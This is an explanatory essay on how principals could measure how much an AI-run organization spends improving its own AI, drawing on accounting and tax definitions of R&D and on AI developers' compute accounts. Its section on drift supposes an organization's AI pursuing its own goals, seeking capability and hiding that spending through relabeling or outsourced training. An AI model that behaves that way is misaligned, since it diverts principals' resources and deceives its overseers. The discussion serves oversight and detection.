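# How much an AI-run organization spends on improving its own AI

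## What the self-improvement share measures and why a principal would ask for it

The self-improvement share is the fraction of an organization's compute or money that goes to making its own AI systems more capable. (Compute is the work that computer chips do, counted in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars.) The measure matters most for an AI-run organization, one in which AI systems make most operating and budget decisions, whoever owns it. Such an organization has principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it should act, such as an owner, a client, a legislature or the public. The products and services they asked for are its commissioned work. Spending on that work helps the principals directly, but spending on the organization's own AI helps them only if it later makes the work they receive better or cheaper.

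For example, some 20,000 farms might jointly own a hail insurer that they set up to settle claims for damaged crops quickly and correctly. AI systems read the drone photographs, decide what to pay, answer the farmers' letters and draw up next year's budget. The farmers are the principals, and settled claims are the commissioned work. The budget has one line for a model that reads photographs better and another for a model that is better at planning, negotiating and writing software. The farmers would like to know why they need the second model.

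The best published figures on this kind of spending come from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. People still run those companies, so the figures are only a proxy for what an AI-run organization would spend.

### What the chips are doing

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training is computation that changes the weights. It usually begins with pretraining, which adjusts the weights until the model predicts text or images well across a very large collection. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as past hail claims labeled with the correct payments. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

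Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, the stages after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific review. An insurer would probably post-train an existing model and never pretrain one, so a count of pretraining alone would be zero.

Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. When the insurer's model estimates the loss from a photograph of flattened barley, that inference is commissioned work. But some training also serves commissioned work, and plenty of inference serves development. A fine-tuning run that only updates crop prices, for example, keeps the claims correct and adds little capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies report their compute under separate headings for the stages of training, evaluation, experimentation,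 internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference includes coding and research agents, which may well be writing the software for the next model.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, gives an idea of how much computing goes into one finished model. It sorts the logged runs by purpose. Besides training the final model, the categories include debugging, failed runs and ablations, which are trials that remove one component to see what it contributed. The study also separates the phases within a run. The researchers periodically paused training to test the model on data it had not seen. Those tests are inference, and they sometimes used other models to score the results. An organization that reported only its final training run, which produces the version put to use, would leave all of this out.

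### The ratio, and how the answer moves

In its simplest form the measure is one division:

self-improvement share = spending on making the organization's own AI more capable ÷ all spending in the same period

Suppose the hail insurer costs $10 million a year to run, of which $6 million is compute. Training and experiments use $1.5 million of that compute, and the engineers and data for them cost another $0.5 million. Self-improvement is then $2 million out of $10 million, or 20%. Counting only compute, it is $1.5 million out of $6 million, or 25%. If the total budget also includes $40 million in claims payouts, the $2 million is only 4% of it. Measured against premium income of $55 million, it is 3.6%. The farmers could be told 25% or 4% from the same accounts, and both figures would be accurate.

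The effect is just as large in real accounts. Research and development is not the same thing as self-improvement, but it is the nearest line in OpenAI's accounts. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a report by the journalist Ed Zitron on the company's audited accounts, puts its 2024 research and development spending at $7.81 billion, its total costs at $12.48 billion and its revenue at $3.7 billion. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) gives $19.18 billion, $34 billion and $13.07 billion for 2025. Research and development therefore fell from 63% to 56% of costs, and from 211% to 147% of revenue. A principal who watched only the ratio would have seen a decline in a year when the spending itself grew about two and a half times.

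Another weakness of revenue as a denominator is that companies book it differently. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes how this affects sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to other developers' models. Anthropic books all the revenue from its models, pays for the compute, and gives the cloud company a share of the proceeds. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from its models and did not pay for the compute. So $100 of customer spending added $100 to Anthropic's denominator but only $20 to OpenAI's.

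The share can also depend on whether it is measured in dollars or chip-hours. Suppose the insurer spends $4.5 million on inference during the day and $1.5 million on training at night, when rented chips cost half as much. The training money buys as many chip-hours as $3 million would by day, so training is 25% of the compute bill but 40% of the chip-hours. The farmers should count money if they fear waste, but chip-hours are more relevant if they fear that the organization is becoming much more capable than hail claims require.

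Owning chips also makes the share harder to measure. Rent appears as an expense in the year the chips do the work. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, more than half of the total, went to Microsoft, which supplies it with computing infrastructure. If the insurer instead buys $12 million of chips that last four years, its cash spending jumps once and then falls, while its accountants record an expense of about $3 million a year. The purchase alone doesn't show how much was spent on self-improvement, because the same chips can process photographs by day and train models by night. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers. Such a move changes an organization's accounts even if the chips do the same work as before.

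Counting chips by use avoids this problem, and Epoch AI tries to do this from outside. Its earlier work tracked who owns AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five large developers use them across research, training and inference. These counts still need care because, as Epoch AI notes, a developer may not be able to redirect to research the capacity that a cloud partner uses to serve its models, so that capacity is not really part of the budget the developer divides.

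The share can also be measured for one year or cumulatively over several. An insurer that spent heavily on training its AI for five years and then stopped has a share of zero this year but still owns everything it built. This year's spending is the right measure for farmers who want to know where their premiums went, but it would badly mislead a regulator who wants to know what the organization can now do.

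For a principal worried about diverted resources, the most useful version is probably the share of running costs, excluding payouts and other money that only passes through the organization, alongside the share of chip-hours that goes to each use. Both should be reported with the absolute amounts.

### Why the share might reveal drift

Suppose the insurer's AI systems have drifted from working for quick and correct settlements to working for something else, perhaps premium growth or a good score on whatever report the farmers read. The self-improvement share is attractive because it might be useful to the farmers even if they have no idea what the new goal is.

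The argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, and used the word "drives" for tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Most actions help with a goal once, but a change to the system's own software or hardware helps with every later action, so even a modest improvement can be worth more than any single action. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would play better in every future game if it improved its algorithm, though the reasoning doesn't depend on chess.

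The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, now known as instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims, including cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources, raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people in a modern society have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to file one. Similarly, an organization could buy itself more capability without craving it.

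So an organization that serves itself would probably spend on its own AI, whatever its goals have become. It might also have reason to hide the spending. Omohundro warns in his talk that a capable system would treat a barrier to self-improvement as another problem to work around, for instance by building a separate agent to do what it is not allowed to do itself. A budget rule is such a barrier, and the insurer could get around it by paying a contractor to train the model and recording the bill as outside services.

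The argument applies less strongly to something as ordinary as a hail insurer than the general statement suggests, and Bostrom supplies some of the reasons. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and acquiring knowledge takes time and effort. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life. The insurer can rent a better model from a developer, much as people hire experts, so it is more suspicious if the insurer trains its own when a rented one would do. Bostrom reserves the strongest version of the claim for an agent with nearly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a similar view by formal methods in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that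 power is useful for most goals, but limited predictive value, because one often cannot tell which option gives more power without knowing the goal. The idea predicts better for agents close to near-absolute power.

Another objection is that agents may not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help with most goals from the claim that agents will go after them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. Thorstad's main target is a much stronger claim, that AI agents would seek power to the point of catastrophe. The farmers need only the modest claim that a drifted organization would tend to overspend on itself, and Thorstad grants that most people do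 pursue money to some degree. Still, it takes evidence to show that agents will pursue what would help them, and researchers have begun to look for it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional claim and tests a language model at successive points in its training, with a second model scoring each answer for signs of instrumentally convergent reasoning. These scores rate text, though, and are unlikely to translate directly into budgets.

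An organization may not be an agent at all. Omohundro mentions in his talk that collective agents often behave irrationally because each of their parts is rational on its own terms. The systems that run training at the insurer might ask for more chips every year simply because their task is to train models. The share would then rise, and the farmers would still lose money, even if the organization as a whole had not drifted towards anything.

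### Why a loyal organization would spend on itself too

If more capability helps with almost any goal, it also helps with settling hail claims. The argument that makes a high self-improvement share look suspicious therefore applies equally to an organization that has not drifted.

Self-Aware Systems (2013), Omohundro's website, describes a "resource balance principle," under which a system should move resources between its parts until one more unit would contribute equally in any of them. The principle holds for any goal, and a loyal organization would follow it. If another dollar of training would save the farmers two dollars in claims handling, an insurer that didn't spend it would be failing them, and a share of zero would be the sign of that failure.

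A principal can't judge from the share alone whether the spending is worthwhile. The insurer in the earlier example spends $2 million on improving its AI and $8 million on handling 10,000 claims, or $800 a claim. The share is 20% whether the new model lowers that cost to $600 or to $780. At $600, the model saves $2 million a year and pays for itself in one year. At $780, it saves $200,000 a year and needs ten years to pay for itself, by which time it will be long obsolete.

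The return to the farmers differs, and so does how soon it arrives. An organization with purposes of its own would also count benefits outside the commission, such as skill at negotiation or gains that arrive after the farmers' contract ends. Those benefits are a better place to look for drift than the size of the share, though they are harder to observe.

The innocent explanation for a high share is even stronger for AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next. According to Mowshowitz, the company also claims that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors who buy shares on those terms have asked for the improvement,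 so even a share close to 100% would not be evidence that the company is disloyal to them. Developers' accounts are therefore a limited guide to the hail insurer, whose principals asked for something other than AI.

These concerns don't mean the share should be zero. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that aims of this kind are features of AI systems to manage rather than failures to eliminate, and that seems right for budgets. A principal who accepts this still has to work out whether anyone can measure the share, what level is justified, and what a change in it shows. Measurement may be difficult because the organization keeps the books and one training run may serve both the farmers and the organization. The justified level depends on what the principals get back and when. If the insurer's figure went from 20% to 35% in a year, drift would be only one possible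 explanation. Chan and colleagues list others for a related ratio, the capital share of AI research, which is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. It can rise because AI systems have taken over work from people, training runs have grown, the price of compute has changed, or somebody is wasting compute.

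## How statisticians, tax law and accounting standards define research and development

The official category closest to self-improvement is research and development (R&D). Statisticians, accountants and tax authorities define it differently because they have different purposes. If the farmers who own the hail insurer asked how much it spends on R&D, the answer would depend on whose definition the insurer used. Statisticians want to know how much new knowledge an economy produces. Accountants care whether a cost has created something of lasting value, and tax authorities want to subsidize research that companies might not otherwise do.

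### Statistics: new knowledge and lasting assets

Many countries measure R&D by the Frascati Manual, which comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its chapter on definitions, the OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), gives five criteria, and an activity has to meet all of them:

- Novel: a business must be looking for findings that are new to it and not already in use in its industry.
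- Creative: the work must pursue original ideas and not just routine changes.
- Uncertain: nobody can fix the outcome, the cost or the time precisely at the start.
- Systematic: the organization plans and budgets for the work and keeps records of it.
- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use the results, including negative ones.

The novelty criterion fits the farmers' question badly. Suppose the insurer trains its planning model by a recipe that every AI developer already knows. The insurer becomes much more capable, but its R&D is zero because it discovers nothing new to the industry. Similarly, the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a consultation draft on how to apply the manual to software, notes that if an organization builds its own model for "algorithmic sovereignty" when equivalent ones are already on sale, the spending might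 not be novel enough to count, though a principal would particularly want to see it.

According to the manual's creativity criterion, creativity in R&D involves human input, and every R&D project needs a researcher. The text dates from 2015, when human involvement could be taken for granted. Read literally, it excludes any project that AI agents plan and carry out by themselves, however much the project improves the next model. An AI-run organization that replaced its last human researchers with agents could therefore report a fall in R&D while its self-improvement share was rising.

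Under the manual, a software project must also depend on a scientific or technological advance and aim to resolve an uncertainty systematically. New algorithms based on new techniques count, but customizing a product for a client usually doesn't, nor does adding features by known methods. *Defining Experimental Development* (Estonian Research Council, 2019) explains that the "development" in R&D is only one stage of product development. It ends when the five criteria no longer apply, which may be long before the product reaches a customer.

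The OECD's draft considers whether each phase of a machine-learning project counts as R&D. Preparing data counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Designing and training a model is in most cases experimental development at best, even if the people doing it call it research. Evaluation counts if it resolves the right kind of uncertainty, as with the last clinical trials before a drug's approval. Monitoring and maintenance rarely count. The draft also warns that automation may make many of these steps routine, which would weaken the case for recording them as R&D. The OECD has since published guidance on software and machine learning to complement the manual.

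An example in the draft, taken from Australian tax guidance, resembles the hail insurer's case. A fictional company sells farmers a tool that tells them when to irrigate, and it wants to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. In each experiment, it trains an algorithm on a different selection of variables and tests its accuracy. The company concludes that the experiments qualify because experts could not have known in advance which variables would work. The insurer could make the same argument for its model that reads photographs, but also for the planning model that the farmers never asked for.

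National accounts, the statistics behind GDP, treat R&D as investment because it creates knowledge that remains useful in later years. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the current rules, the *System of National Accounts 2025*, in June 2025. A draft of its chapter on digital products, *Digitalisation*, classifies AI as a type of software and data as a separate asset. Both count as investment if they are used in production for more than a year.

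The draft generally values training data separately from the AI, because the data may have other uses. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note that preceded the revision, adds that statisticians would count the data twice if they recorded it both as an asset and as part of the model. The note accepts that, as a result, the market price of a model may include the cost of its training data, while the recorded value of a model built in-house does not.

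The draft chapter also does not count an AI system's improvement through use as investment, since the cost of that learning is probably small. This makes sense for GDP, but it means an organization's AI could become more capable without any recorded investment.

### Accounting: when a cost becomes an asset

Accounting rules on R&D are mostly about whether a company expenses a cost or capitalizes it. A company that expenses a cost subtracts the full amount from that year's profit. If it capitalizes the cost, it records an asset and spreads the cost over the years it uses the asset.

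In the United States, Accounting Standards Codification (ASC) 730 defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that might be useful in a new product or process. Development turns knowledge into a plan or design for something new or significantly better, and excludes routine alterations. Companies normally expense all research and development costs. Amazon, quoted in the OECD's draft, told the US financial regulator that any dividing line would be imprecise because it researches, develops and maintains products simultaneously.

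The accounting firm Crowe points out that US rules include no standard specifically for AI, so companies have to use standards that mostly predate it. Software that an organization uses itself falls under ASC 350-40. KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) explains that this "internal-use" software includes AI that paying customers can reach only over a network, which covers some popular chatbots. A company expenses the early costs of such a project, then capitalizes the direct costs once the project passes a threshold.

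The US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) changed that threshold in September 2025. Under the new version, according to Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, capitalization begins when management has committed the funding and the organization will probably complete the software and use it as intended. According to the amendment, which Deloitte quotes, significant doubt remains if the software has novel or unproven features that coding and testing haven't yet shown to work, or if its main performance requirements are still unknown or changing substantially. The amendment becomes compulsory for financial years that begin after December 15, 2027, though companies can adopt it earlier. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* quotes the board's expectation that companies will capitalize less of the software they provide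 through the cloud.

An organization is therefore likely to record an ambitious AI training run as an expense, but may record a predictable one as an asset. If the insurer's training became more predictable, its R&D expense could fall even if it used the same number of chips for the same number of hours.

Most countries outside the United States use international accounting standards, in which IAS 38 covers intangible assets such as software. It divides a project into a research phase and a development phase. Research is the search for new scientific or technical knowledge, and the company expenses what it spends on it. Development applies knowledge to the design of something new or substantially improved. The company must capitalize development costs once it can demonstrate that completion is technically feasible, that it intends to finish and has the resources to do so, that it can use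 or sell the result, how the result will bring benefits, and that it can measure the cost reliably. If the company can't tell the two phases apart, it treats all the spending as research.

Suppose the insurer spends $1.5 million on training and meets all six conditions after spending the first $1 million. In its accounts for the year, it records $1 million as an expense and $500,000 as a new asset. A farmer who looked only at the expense would miss a third of the training spending.

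### Tax law: what a government will pay for

US tax law lets companies deduct research costs from their income and separately gives them a credit that reduces their tax bill. For tax years that began in 2025 or later, Section 174A of the tax code lets companies deduct the cost of research in the United States immediately or spread it over at least five years. It treats software development as research. Companies still have to spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years.

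The section 41 credit has a stricter, four-part test. The costs must qualify under section 174A, and the work must be aimed at discovering information that is technological in nature. The company must intend to use that information for a new or improved product, process or piece of software. Substantially all of the work, defined in Treasury regulations as at least 80%, must be part of a process of experimentation. Adapting an existing product to one customer's needs doesn't qualify, and neither does routine data collection or quality control.

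Software for a company's own administration, such as finance or personnel, qualifies only if it also brings a substantial and economically significant improvement, carries a significant economic risk for the company developing it, and has no commercially available equivalent. The only costs that count under Section 41 are wages, physical supplies, payments for the use of computers and part of what contractors charge. Data licenses and chips that the company owns don't count.

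In the United Kingdom, to qualify for research and development tax relief, a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field couldn't readily resolve. For accounting periods that began on or after April 1, 2023, companies can include the cost of cloud computing and data licenses used in such projects, with restrictions on licenses that would let the company resell or share the data. According to the OECD's draft, the UK tax authority's 2016 guidance on applying the definition to software counts testing if the results feed back into development, but not if it only confirms that a finished product works.

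### The same six activities under each definition

The table applies these rules to an organization that trains and runs its own models on rented computers and gives its clients access over a network. It leaves out section 174A, which mainly affects the timing of deductions. The entries are typical results, and a project's details could change many of them.

| Activity | Frascati Manual | National accounts (2025) | US accounting | IAS 38 | US credit (section 41) | UK relief |
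|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | R&D if it seeks something new to the industry | Investment if the model lasts over a year | Expense while novel features are unproven, then an asset | Expense until it meets the six conditions | Yes, if it involves experimentation | Yes, if it tackles a real technological uncertainty |
| Routine fine-tuning on client data | Not R&D | Running cost, unless a major improvement | Expense, unless it adds new functions | Usually an expense | No | No |
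| Failed experiments | R&D | Usually investment, as part of the cost of R&D | Expense | Expense | Yes | Yes |
| Buying training data | R&D only if exclusively for an R&D project | Separate asset if useful for over a year | Asset if it has other uses; otherwise depends on the project's stage | Usually an asset | No | Yes, with restrictions |
| Evaluation | R&D if it resolves technical uncertainty | Part of the model's cost before release | Depends on the project's stage; expense after release | Depends on the phase; expense after release | Yes for experiments, no for quality control | Yes, if results feed back into development |
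| Coding agents used in-house | Depends on the project, which needs a human researcher | Part of the cost of lasting software they build | Asset if directly traceable to a qualifying project | Asset if directly traceable to qualifying development | Unclear for payments per token | Yes, for the part used in R&D |

The definitions differ largely in how they treat uncertainty. The Frascati Manual and both countries' tax rules require it for work to count as research, while accounting standards treat it as a reason not to record the work as an asset. A failed experiment can therefore count as R&D in official statistics but leave no asset on the balance sheet.

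The rules also use different standards of comparison. The manual compares the work with what the industry already uses, the UK with what a competent professional could work out, and US regulations with the information available to the company itself. The insurer's planning model, trained with a well-known method, would therefore not count as R&D under the manual but might qualify for a US tax credit if the insurer had to experiment to make it work.

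"Internal-use software" has different meanings in US accounting and US tax law. In accounting, the term covers a model that customers reach over a network. For the US research tax credit, software that lets customers start tasks or look at their data on the company's system is generally not internal-use, so it doesn't have to meet the stricter test for internal-use software.

The rules agree most on fine-tuning. EisnerAmper, another accounting firm, advises companies to expense the cost of updating a model with new data unless the update adds functionality. That exception could apply to training on a client's data, which can give a model new skills as well as new facts. KPMG suggests involving the software developers in deciding whether retraining has created new abilities or only kept existing ones current, but in an AI-run organization the developers would probably be the AI systems whose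 budget is in question.

Spending on coding agents is harder to classify. In Deloitte's example, a company uses 350,000 prepaid credits in a month, of which 200,000 go to developing a piece of software, 100,000 to maintaining older software and 50,000 to general research. The company may capitalize the cost of the 200,000 and expenses the rest. The accounting would be the same whether the new software was the insurer's claims system, which serves the farmers, or training code for the next planning model, which is self-improvement.

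None of these definitions depends on whose capability the work improves. The stricter US test for administrative software comes closest to doing so, and Australia excludes software for internal administration from its main category of R&D. Both rules separate work for the organization from work for its customers, but they do so based on what the software is for. A general model that answers farmers' letters could count as customer software, even if the insurer had trained it mainly to get better at planning and negotiation.

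### How tax rules reward the research label

Tax relief gives an organization a reason to describe ordinary spending as research. Under the simplified version of the US credit, a company receives 14% of the amount by which its qualifying costs exceed half their average over the previous three years. If the insurer has $1 million of qualifying costs every year, its credit is $70,000. If it then relabels $500,000 of routine fine-tuning as experimentation, the credit doubles to $140,000 without any change in the work.

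The incentive can also reverse, so that a company gains by not labeling its spending as research. For tax years that began from 2022 to 2024, US companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, and the law counted software development as research. A company that spent $1.5 million on training could deduct only $150,000 of it in the first year. Since 2025, it can deduct the full amount at once. A principal who compared tax figures from 2024 and 2025 might therefore see research spending increase only because the organization no longer had a tax reason to avoid the label.

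One UK tax rule depends on the share of a company's spending that goes to R&D. A small or medium-sized company that makes a loss can get up to about £27 for every £100 of R&D if R&D makes up at least 30% of its total costs, and about £16 if it makes up less. A company with total costs of £10 million would get about £470,000 for £2.9 million of R&D and about £809,000 for £3 million. Reclassifying £100,000 of other costs as R&D could therefore bring in about £339,000 more.

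An organization run almost entirely by AI might not benefit much from the UK's research and development tax credit, because the country normally limits the cash payment based on the company's payroll taxes. The US credit has no such limit for rented computers, but it favors renting chips over buying them.

Tax authorities check claims and can reject them, which discourages the most blatant relabeling, but where a project begins and ends is still partly a matter of judgment. According to the OECD's draft, the UK guidance sometimes lets a company combine separate pieces of work into one project if together they serve a technological advance. An organization that wanted to hide its self-improvement could also choose not to claim the tax relief. A principal should at least compare the research figure the organization gives the tax authority with the one it gives its owners.

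### Categories a principal could adopt

A principal needs categories based on what the spending is for. The headings that Chan and colleagues proposed for compute, such as training and internal inference, would still be useful as a second breakdown, because a change in stated purpose would be more suspicious if the computing stayed the same. Five categories of purpose are probably enough:

- Commissioned service: delivering the work that the principals asked for. At the insurer, this is mostly inference on photographs and letters.
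- Upkeep: training, data and testing that keep the service at its agreed standard, such as an update to crop prices.
- Commissioned improvement: development that should make a particular service better or cheaper, with a target that the principals approved beforehand. The model that reads photographs better belongs here.
- General capability: development of the organization's own AI without such a target. The planning model belongs here unless the farmers decide that they want it.
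- Unassigned development: work that serves both kinds of improvement, or whose purpose is still unclear.

The self-improvement share is the sum of the last three categories divided by all spending. For example, the insurer's $2 million might consist of $900,000 for the photograph model, $700,000 for the planning model and $400,000 for experiments that helped both. That is still 20% of its $10 million budget, but the farmers can now see that between 7% and 11% goes to general capability. A large unassigned category would be a reason to ask for better records.

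Supporting costs belong in the same category as the work they support. The costs of failed experiments, data, evaluations and coding agents therefore count toward the model they were meant to improve. A pretraining run usually counts as general capability, because it improves a model at many tasks. The same rule applies to contractors' bills, so outsourced training still counts. None of this depends on whether a human researcher took part, the method was new, or the accountants recorded an asset.

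The line between upkeep and improvement is the easiest to abuse, since an organization could describe almost any training as upkeep. The principals can borrow from the US accounting rules for software that companies sell, which distinguish updates that significantly improve a product from those that only keep it current. If a retrained model can do something useful that the old one couldn't, the cost of retraining counts as improvement. Before the training starts, the farmers or their auditor should choose the tests that decide this.

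## What AI companies' accounts show about training, experiments and serving customers

AI developers' accounts usually separate the cost of serving customers from research and development, but each figure can mix compute with salaries and other costs, so outsiders have to work out how much of each is compute. Epoch AI has done this for OpenAI's 2024 spending. It has also published a breakdown for Anthropic and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which both first sold shares to the public in January 2026. In the table, R&D compute covers training, experiments and other research computing, and a prospectus is the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public.

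| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of compute | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports of documents for investors |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% | Reported figures |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports of training costs and profit margin |
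| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Prospectus |

The R&D shares range from about half to 95%, probably in large part because the companies differ in how much they sell. Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million in the half-year and needed little inference to earn it. If its customers had used ten times as much inference and its research had stayed the same, its R&D share would have been 67%. All four companies exist to develop AI, so none of these shares would be normal for an organization in another business, such as hail insurance.

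R&D compute is a smaller share of total spending than of compute spending. It made up 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's and 59% of Z.ai's. An AI-run organization would have few salaries to pay, which by itself would raise that share. If Anthropic had done the same computing without the $2.9 billion it spent on staff and other costs, R&D compute would have been 60% of its expenses.

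### How OpenAI's split changed

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents that investors saw in September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only the part assigned to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added training and research together, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. A three-year period would have raised research compute to $3 billion and the R&D share to 77%, while the unadjusted $1 billion would have given a share of 69%.

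The $1.8 billion for inference probably leaves out a good deal of spending, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and pays for that computing itself. If Microsoft spent $1 billion on this in 2024, R&D was only 64% of all spending on computing with or for OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI describes OpenAI's 2025 compute spending as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. It also says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with more than $8 billion going to R&D. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute therefore grew by about two thirds in 2025. Inference spending grew much faster, so R&D's share of the total fell from 74% to about 50%.

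OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 allow a rough check. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says that the Financial Times verified the accounts and that close to half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Of that roughly $17 billion, $10.59 billion was for research and development. This suggests a split between research and development and other uses that is closer to 60:40 than to 50:50, although OpenAI also rents computers from other companies and may pay Microsoft for more than computing.

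The same accounts show why R&D spending is a poor measure of R&D compute. Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's costs, but the R&D spending that went to Microsoft made up only 31%. The rest of the R&D spending included whatever OpenAI paid its researchers and its other suppliers.

### Final training runs and the experiments behind them

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. If the hail insurer had OpenAI's ratio and told the farmers only about its final runs, they would hear about roughly $144,000 of its $1.5 million in spending.

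The totals come from OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 and from the two prospectuses, which give $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai over periods of a year. The companies don't publish the cost of each final run, so Denain and Wu calculate it from the amount of computation:

cost of a run = arithmetic operations in the training ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour

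Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Nobody outside the companies knows it precisely, and the hourly price of a chip is uncertain too. If a model needed 3 trillion trillion operations on Nvidia's H800 chips, which can each perform about 989 trillion a second, training it cost about $6.7 million at 25% utilization and $2 per chip per hour. With Denain and Wu's ranges for ordinary training, 15% to 35% utilization and $1.50 to $3 an hour, the cost could be from $3.6 million to $17 million.

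Epoch AI had better evidence about the computers used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than about the number of operations, so it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 chips by 90 to 165 days and by the same range of prices. This gives estimates from about $130 million to $1.2 billion for a single run.

MiniMax's higher ratio depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train (range $5 million to $51 million), and it accounts for about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's ratio drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments for those models. The total is also in doubt, because Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax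 spent almost nothing in the first three months. If the nine-month figure is correct, MiniMax's ratio is lower than 22.6%.

Z.ai's total covers only the fees that the company paid to outside suppliers of computing. Z.ai also uses some hardware of its own, so its full R&D compute was higher.

All three ratios are shares of spending. Shares of computation would differ, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips sit idle between trials or while somebody fixes a failed job. If final runs reached 30% utilization and everything else reached 15%, OpenAI's final runs, which took 9.6% of the money, would have done about 18% of the computation.

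Even with these uncertainties, it seems safe to say that final runs are a minority of R&D compute at all three companies. It is much harder to say why the ratios differ. Denain and Wu hypothesize that a company at the frontier, meaning one with the most capable models, has to experiment more because it must find out which of many plausible research directions work at scale. A company that is catching up can read about the successful ones, hear rumors or study how a rival's model behaves, and sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. It can also train on the rival model's outputs, a method known as distillation.

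MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, for distillation. Z.ai does not fit, because its ratio is close to OpenAI's even though it spends far less and is further from the frontier. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

If the hypothesis is right, the farmers can check how much of the insurer's R&D compute goes to experiments. Reading hail photographs is a well-understood problem, so an insurer following a known method should need few experiments. If it devoted nine tenths of its R&D compute to them, as OpenAI did, it would be either working inefficiently or exploring something the farmers hadn't asked for.

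### Anthropic's filings

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish its accounts. It filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US financial regulator on October 26 and amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter results. The accounts report "compute and infrastructure" as a single expense. It was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to $18.808 billion.

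Anthropic highlights a measure it calls compute efficiency, which is its revenue divided by its spending on compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that it rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra puts it at 1.72 in the third quarter. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, gives the inverse, reporting that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by mid-2026.

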